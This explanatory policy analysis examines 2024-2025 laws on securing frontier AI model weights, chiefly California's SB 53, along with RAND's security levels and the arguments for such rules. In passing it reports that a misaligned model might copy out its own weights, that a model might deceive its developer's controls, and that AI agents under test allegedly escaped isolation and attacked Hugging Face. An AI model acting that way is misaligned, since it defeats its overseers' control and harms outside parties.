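# Laws of 2024 and 2025 on securing frontier AI model weights, and the arguments that carried them

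## Model weights, who might steal them, and how to tell which argument persuaded lawmakers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly at each step. By the end, they encode nearly everything the model can do. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model without the developer's involvement.

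In 2024 and 2025, several governments made rules about protecting model weights. California included them in SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, New York in the RAISE Act, and the European Union in the AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice. The US federal government used export rules and executive orders, some of which lasted only months. Specialists call this protection "weight security" and the unauthorized copying of weights out of a developer's systems "exfiltration."

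Advocates have given two main reasons for rules on securing model weights. The Chinese-theft argument is that the Chinese state or Chinese firms will steal American models. The catastrophic-misuse argument is that someone will use a stolen model to cause mass harm, and that it matters little who. Speakers often use both arguments together, but this does not show that either one persuaded the people who adopted a particular rule.

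### What a thief gains

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. It draws largely on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND's case for concentrating on weights starts with the cost of building a frontier model. An attacker starting from nothing needs chips, data and engineering methods. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

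An attacker who already has a model's weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to generate answers. The architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, is hard to keep secret, and an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the $78 million that a thief avoids spending would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

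The cost of developing a frontier model has grown since. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights that represent billions of dollars in research and development. A stolen copy is still worth somewhat less than the training run, because the thief gets the finished model without the data, code and staff needed to produce its successor.

Theft also removes most of the protections that make a commercial model safe to offer. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system around it, meaning the user interface, the safety filters and the setting in which people use it. The developer runs the filters, monitors usage and closes accounts through its own servers, so these controls don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests,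 but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The developer cannot patch the stolen copy or recall it.

A thief who has the weights is in the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. RAND left open-weight models out because securing published weights has no purpose, adding that developers should weigh the risks before publishing.

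Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. A data centre can therefore slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves. At one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about 93 days to transfer. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

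RAND counted at least one leak of weights from a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. People with legitimate access leaked both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

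### RAND's scale, and where developers stand on it

RAND's lasting contribution was a set of terms for describing threats to model weights and defenses against them. Its researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

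| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
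| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

On RAND's scale, SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and SL4 is the first meant to stop intelligence agencies. A rule requiring SL3 would therefore address a disgruntled employee but not a capable foreign intelligence service. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It declined to prescribe a level for any particular model and called its lists of measures informational, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker,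 while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Later work has extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for the methods and know-how behind a model. A cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force has begun to specify the top level in detail. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft also counts the model itself as a possible thief, since a misaligned system might try to copy its own weights out.

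Developers do not publish where they stand on the scale, so the available estimates are informed guesses. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 draft, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. A 2026 newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also cites a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without authorization is less serious than stealing its weights, but the breach does not suggest that the company was ready to resist an intelligence service.

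*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from Anthropic's policy that lists the attackers the company's ASL-3 standard, one of its internal security tiers, must withstand. The list includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it includes state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques.

### The two arguments at full strength

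The argument about Chinese theft starts from American developers' lead, which the US government has tried to protect since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Developers use those chips to train models, so a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights obtains the result of computing power its country could not legally buy. The gain may also compound, because a thief could use the stolen model to help develop the next one. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of frontier models' value to come from doing AI research inside the companies that build them.

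Gekker and colleagues call weights priority targets for state intelligence services. The experts they consulted ranked a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important item on their agenda. Gekker and colleagues also cite the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets to benefit China, although the files he stole covered chips and data-centre software, not weights. Several of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose this interest.

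On this view the harm is complete once the copy exists. Nobody has to attack anyone with it.

Models age quickly, which weakens the argument that securing weights protects a lead over rivals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a rival can match today's model in two years with an eighth of the computing, without stealing anything. A rival might also gain more by stealing methods, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Rules that cover only weights would then protect less of the lead than their supporters hope. Supporters can answer that two years is a long time if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

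The catastrophic-misuse argument starts from the possibility that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or find flaws in power-grid software faster than engineers repair them. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious users and block them, but these safeguards depend on the developer controlling every copy. After a theft, the thief decides whether any safeguards remain, and can pass the file on. Most of the victims would be people who never dealt with the developer, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, which gives a government grounds to step in. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, takes the same mismatch between developers' incentives and the public interest as a working assumption.

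The misuse argument depends on the guarded model being more useful for causing harm than the models anyone can download. If an open-weight model would serve a terrorist group just as well, the group has no reason to steal the closed one, and securing it prevents little. This advantage changes with every release, so a legislator voting on a permanent statute has to guess how large it will be.

Some thefts fit only one of the arguments. If a Chinese firm copies a model to sell a cheaper chatbot, the theft fits the Chinese-theft argument but involves no catastrophe. If a criminal gang copies one to attack hospitals, China is not involved. Other thefts fit more than one argument, because a state may steal a model to misuse it, for instance in cyberattacks, or may steal it for advantage and then lose control of its own copy. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary posted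 on a forum of the effective altruism movement, combines the arguments this way, with state-level attackers as the thieves and catastrophic misuse as the result. So an advocate who mentions foreign spies may not be making the Chinese-theft argument.

### What the companies had already promised

Lawmakers may also have included a weight-security clause simply because companies had already agreed to it. Schuett and colleagues note that American developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, before any binding law existed. In October of that year, the G7 governments issued a Code of Conduct calling on developers of advanced AI to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, with securing model weights as an example. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to invest in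 cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

Companies then adopted safety frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with one, more than double the earlier number. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve such policies and lists the security of model weights among the elements they share. By the time legislators in California and New York took up their bills, they could copy a clause on weights from documents the industry had signed. Under this explanation, which we can call codification, lawmakers wrote existing promises into law.

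If a law codifies what companies already do, we would expect its wording to be close to theirs. SB 53, for example, also refers to "unreleased" weights. We would also expect the law to require companies to describe their security, whereas a bolder law would set a required level. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar approach for separate reasons. They advised governments to begin mostly with high-level principles under close supervision and to write detailed rules later, because the risks were poorly understood and the practices were new.

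A legislator could still have had good reason to turn a promise into law, because a company can drop a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached dangerous limits. Those pledges did not cover weight security, but a lawmaker might fear that companies would do the same with security promises.

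Codification of the companies' existing promises can explain why lawmakers had a clause available and why there was no fight over it. But this explanation is incomplete, because the companies' reasons for making those promises ultimately concerned theft and misuse.

### Clues in the text of a law

A feature of a law is evidence that one argument persuaded lawmakers only if lawmakers who believed that argument would have been more likely to include it than lawmakers who believed the other. Five features pass this test to some degree.

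A named adversary is the clearest sign of which argument persuaded lawmakers. Drafters worried about China can name it or attach a list of countries, as the federal export controls on model weights did. When a law names no country, the motive is harder to infer. Foreign policy is a federal responsibility, so a state legislator who feared Chinese spies might still have left China out of a bill.

The event that triggers a reporting duty is also evidence of which argument persuaded lawmakers. If a developer must report a theft only after someone has died or been injured, the drafters can hardly have seen the loss of the model as the main harm. A duty to report every theft is weaker evidence that they did, because drafters worried about misuse would also want to hear of a theft early, while there is time to prepare.

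A law's definition of harm is a better guide to which argument persuaded lawmakers. A definition that lists deaths, injuries and property damage suggests the misuse argument, while one that lists a lost technological lead or a stronger foreign military suggests the theft argument. Some phrases, especially "national security", fit either.

The choice of enforcer is also some evidence of which argument persuaded lawmakers. Lawmakers worried about a foreign thief would naturally choose officials who license exports or catch spies, while those worried about a disaster would naturally choose an emergency-services office. The states had fewer options here too, since neither California nor New York has an export-control bureau.

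The last clue is the strength of the attacker that the developer must keep out. On RAND's scale, the dividing line is between SL3 and SL4. Drafters who mainly feared a foreign intelligence service would have little use for a standard that such a service can defeat, and the developers' own policies show how easy it is to write one. Even a requirement of SL4 or higher would not establish which argument persuaded lawmakers, because the thief in the misuse argument can also be a state. For the EU Code of Practice, the answer depends largely on how the drafters defined the attackers in its security goal.

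Two other features of a law don't show which argument persuaded lawmakers. Lawmakers often exempt open-weight models from weight-security duties. This isn't evidence that they were unconcerned about China, whose firms can download those models freely, because nobody can steal what its owner has given away, and a drafter persuaded by either argument would see that. Protection against insiders is also consistent with both arguments. An employee who copies weights may be working for Beijing, a criminal gang or himself, and the RAND team found broad agreement among its experts that insiders were a significant risk whoever was behind them.

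### Why the text cannot show what moved votes

These clues all concern declared purpose, so they are much better evidence of what problem the drafters set out to address than of why a majority agreed. Sponsors write a bill's findings partly to win support, so they choose reasons they expect colleagues to accept. Members vote on whole bills, so one who cared only about protecting whistleblowers would have voted for the weight-security clause too. Some vote with their party or as part of a bargain. A clause that nobody opposed may have passed without any argument for it persuading anyone.

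Evidence of which argument persuaded lawmakers has to come from outside a law's final text. Successive drafts are the best source because they are dated. If a clause on weights appears or changes soon after a committee or an interest group asked for it on stated grounds, that is fairly good evidence that the grounds mattered. The next best source is statements lawmakers made before they voted. Committee analyses show which reasons members were given, though not which they believed. Letters from supporters and opponents show which arguments the writers thought would persuade that audience, and an advocate may well lead with China in Washington and with bioweapons in Sacramento. Explanations given after the vote are the least trustworthy, since by then a politician knows which reasons have held up. For some provisions none of this material exists, so the record does not settle the question.

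### A test case

A hypothetical theft shows how the laws differ. A foreign intelligence service breaks into the systems of an American developer large enough for every law discussed here to apply, and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The developer discovers the theft. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that the service has used the model against anyone.

If the service is Chinese, people who accept the Chinese-theft argument would see the theft itself as the disaster, while those who accept the misuse argument would see it as a grave warning of a disaster that may never come. The theft is realistic in one respect, because stopping such an attacker would take SL4 or SL5 security and the estimates above put most developers at SL3 or below. For each law, one can then ask whether the developer broke a duty by failing to keep the service out, whether it must tell the government,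 which office and how soon, and whether anyone faces a penalty.

The main instruments, with the voluntary promises that came before them, are these:

| Adopted | Instrument | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 Code of Conduct | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
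| January 2025 | US export rule covering model weights | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| January 2025 | US executive order on AI infrastructure | President Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
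| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | The legislature amended it in 2026; it takes effect in January 2027 |

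## What California's SB 53 requires on model weights

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish a description of their own practices and follow it. It sets no required level of security for model weights, so the protection depends heavily on what each company chooses to write.

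### Who is covered

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so the duties can start before training ends. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. None of these definitions depends on the country where the developer is based.

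The revenue threshold matters because SB 53 deals with preventing theft in the framework, which only large frontier developers have to write. The act would not require a start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money, and had little revenue, to describe how it guards the weights. A thief could do as much with the start-up's model as with a richer company's. Neither the Chinese-theft argument nor the misuse argument explains this gap. It probably exists because legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, as they wrote in the act's findings, but that reason doesn't apply to a start-up with a frontier model.

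| Rule | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty under the act's penalty section | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

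The last row contains an oddity. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

### Item (7)

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, and to publish it on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. Under item (7), the developer must describe its approach to cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York's legislature later copied the clause.

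The word "unreleased" excludes open-weight models. It is also slightly ambiguous about models that a company sells access to without releasing the weights. The better reading is that item (7) covers them, because the act defines "model weight" separately, so "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the product built on them. The Seoul commitments support this reading by pairing "unreleased" with "proprietary". Under the other reading, the clause would stop protecting a model on the day it went on sale, when most thieves would learn of its value.

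"Modification" covers sabotage, such as an intruder altering a model so that it misbehaves on command, and "transfer" covers copying. Neither word clearly covers someone who uses a model without permission but without altering or copying its weights, as the unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reportedly did in April 2026.

The phrase "internal or external parties" covers employees and contractors as well as hackers. The act does not define "party", and the word would not easily describe a model that copied its own weights out of the company. Item (10) addresses that possibility more directly by requiring the developer to describe how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

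Item (7) does not specify an attacker or require any particular technical measure, and the act does not mention RAND's security levels. Item (1) requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but lets the developer choose the standards. A company at SL2 could satisfy item (7) by describing its security honestly. The Attorney General could perhaps challenge a very vague description, because the act penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document", but nobody has established how much detail the act requires.

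### How a company's promise becomes its legal duty

The words "comply with" matter most, because they make it illegal for a large frontier developer not to follow its own framework, whatever the framework contains. Before SB 53, a company that published a security policy and then ignored it risked mainly embarrassment.

SB 53 leaves the developer to decide which attackers its framework covers. If the framework excludes targeted state operations, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did in 2025, the developer does not break its promise when a foreign intelligence service steals the weights in such an operation. It would break its promise if an employee stole them because the company had never built the controls it described.

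The arrangement gives company lawyers a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to stopping intelligence services takes on a legal risk that a rival with weaker commitments avoids. Customers and the press may push for stronger commitments, since the frameworks are public and easy to compare. But they can judge only what a company publishes, and companies have more reason to be vague about security than about any other part of the framework.

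*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the act's general design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them choose their practices, collects evidence about the results and keeps the power to check. A detailed rule written too early might lock in the wrong measures. This argument is reasonable for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where methods are still new. It is weaker for SL1 and SL2 security, which the legislature could have required without guessing about the future, because RAND's experts largely agreed on it in 2024.

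A developer can also weaken the security commitments in its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The act sets no standard for that justification. A company that weakened a commitment would still have to do so publicly, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 did not require.

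### Redactions and misleading statements

Because a published account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them, the act lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clause does not require the developer to send that text to the state.

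The exception covers most of what an outsider would need to judge a company's security under item (7). Some of this, such as the layout of the company's internal network, is information few people would want published. The five-year rule suggests that legislators expected an investigator to ask for the redacted passages after something had gone wrong.

The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for redactions in the published frameworks. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A large developer that redacts most of its security plan therefore still cannot claim to have carried out the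 plan when it knows it has not.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the act gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Weight security may be the hardest case for such a system. Users have evidence when a chatbot gives them dangerous advice, but outsiders won't know that a server lacks a security control until an insider mentions it or a thief finds it.

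### When a theft becomes a reportable incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
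- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. A company whose model deceives its monitors may have to report this within 15 days, even if no one has stolen the weights. But a company whose weights are stolen need not report the theft under the first heading until someone dies or is injured. This suggests that the legislature did not see the loss of a model as the main harm.

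A second deadline gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, after discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline does little for weights, because under the first heading a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after an injury. The rule therefore doesn't require a warning before a stolen model first injures someone, though it could require one before further injuries.

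SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The word "storage" can cover poorly guarded weights, but the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

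A Chinese company that stole a model to sell a cheaper chatbot would not create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Even if the stolen file were worth several billion dollars, its loss would not count, because it would not result from anything the model did. The act also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. Even some military uses fall outside the definition. The cyberattack category requires the model to act without human oversight, so it would not cover an attack on a power grid in which foreign officers closely directed a stolen model. SB 53's definition of harm clearly follows the catastrophic-misuse argument.

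The act's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, defines the same event more widely. Under this definition, a theft of weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to property damage or loss, and the model need only be a general-purpose model, not a frontier model. The wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, but it creates no duty to report to the state. A security engineer who guards weights would usually qualify. She is protected when she reports, with reasonable cause, a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act's main chapter. The chapter does not protect her for reporting a theft that involves neither, though California's general whistleblower law might.

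The act exempts reports to the Office of Emergency Services from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish only an anonymized summary each year. The office or the Attorney General may pass a report to the federal government, but neither has to, even if a Chinese intelligence service were behind a theft.

### The test case under SB 53

SB 53 does not require the developer in the hypothetical theft to report it as a weight incident, because nobody has yet been harmed. The other three categories of reportable incident don't apply either, since the model has not caused harm, escaped anyone's control or deceived anyone. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. But these summaries only have to cover risk from the developer's internal use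 of its models, which does not include a stolen copy on a foreign server.

If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's weights, whether the developer broke the law depends on its framework. If the framework described two independent layers of protection and the developer built only one, the Attorney General could sue for the failure to comply that the theft exposed. There would be no violation, on the most natural reading, if the developer had done everything it described and the service got in anyway. The framework could also create a duty to notify, because item (8) requires the developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised there to tell the government about every theft of weights would have to do so.

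The act sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General may bring a case. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The Attorney General might seek a larger total by counting several violations, and a public finding that a company had ignored its own security plan could cost it more than the fine. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

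If the foreign service used the stolen model six months later and someone was hurt, the theft would become reportable. The 15-day deadline would start when the developer discovered the incident, which would require connecting the injury to a copy of the model running on machines the developer cannot monitor. If the law required developers to report the theft itself, the state would have those six months to prepare.

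### Enforcement since January 2026

In February 2026 the act's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge its effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The first serious pressure came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and described wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

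California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. No suit appears to have been filed under SB 53's own penalty section by early December. The complaint's opening pages allege that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate containment and misled the public about its precautions; the case is not about stolen weights.

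Bonta may have chosen the law he sued under for its remedies. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, one four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, and Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to fix a security system would matter more than a fine to most people worried about theft, whichever of the two arguments they accept.

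The complaint does suggest how a case over weight security might go. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a similar failure when a developer doesn't follow its published framework. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that every major AI lab had faced the same problem. If Bonta is right, the state struggled to get facts about incidents that had already made headlines, and it would find it even harder to get facts about a theft that hadn't become public.

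### Proposals to tighten the act

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in the act's injury requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that advocates of regulation had asked for a lower bar for incidents because the act's was so high. Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to recommend changes. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the agencies were to consider adding loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack to the definition of critical safety incidents, and having independent organisations verify the companies' frameworks. The order's list omits thefts of weights that hurt nobody, though the same objection to requiring injury applies to them.

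Newsom had by then signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws could together supply the inspectors that SB 53 lacks. The September order left several matters for recommendation, including whether frontier developers must let those inspectors in.

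The recommendations went further than the order. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported on 18 November that they would have the state set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards, and widen incident reporting. Baseline standards would change weight security the most, because a company could no longer satisfy the law by following a weak plan of its own. The recommendations would also let the state order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Such an order would affect only the developer's own servers and not copies held elsewhere, so weight security would become more important. None of these recommendations was law when Newsom announced them.

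### Federal attempts to override state law

SB 53 does not apply where a federal statute or valid federal rule preempts, or overrides, it. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden SB 53. In July 2025, before the act passed, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband grants. The White House released a framework for legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal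 regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts these moves and the reply of Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law. The Justice Department did challenge Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law before a court ruled, so the administration's theory remains largely untested.

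A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to SB 53's subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft in June 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Like SB 53, it covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. One clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Item (7) and the incident rule fall within those fields. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, California would keep SB 53 as it stands but could not extend its incident rule to thefts that cause no injury.

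On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that reverses much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls the new clause "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Whether SB 53's clause on weights survived would then depend on how it compared with whatever security duty Congress wrote. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) read the midterm results as a mandate to act on AI, though they found it still unclear what form that action would take.

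## How California's weight-security clause was written, and the reasons given for it

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. The legislature passed his first, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025. Three weeks later, SB 53 contained a clause on model weights. Over the next two months, Wiener narrowed both the clause and the rule on reporting stolen weights to meet opponents' objections.

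### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards in place before training a frontier model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025. It covered models above the same computing threshold as SB 53 if they also cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would also have needed independent auditors and the ability to shut a model down, and a new state board would have issued rules. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it. For a $100 million model, that is about $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

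SB 1047 would have required safeguards for model weights, while SB 53 requires large developers to describe their safeguards and follow that description.

Newsom objected to SB 1047's general design. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

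In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with critics who said that AI's "potential national security implications" were not California's to regulate. He pointed to federal work on guidance about national security risks, and to his own order telling state agencies to study how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. Neither example involved a foreign government stealing a model, but a legislator who feared Chinese theft could later have cited the governor's view that national security was a proper subject for state law.

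### The paragraph in the California Report

Newsom asked three experts to lead the new study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025. It set out principles for legislators and listed subjects on which AI developers should tell the public more, but took no position on any bill.

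Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose, among other things, how well they could "secure unreleased model weights from both company-internal and company-external exfiltration". They called this a clear priority because weights are "high-value assets" and many applications depend on them.

This reason does not clearly fit either of the two main arguments for weight security. The high value of weights could support the Chinese-theft argument, but high value is a reason to guard any property. Dependence is harder to connect with copying, because a hospital that relies on a model still has it after a thief makes a copy. Dependence matters more if an intruder alters the weights, or if a thief studies a copy to find inputs that make products built on the model misbehave. Bommasani and colleagues seem to have thought of weights partly as infrastructure.

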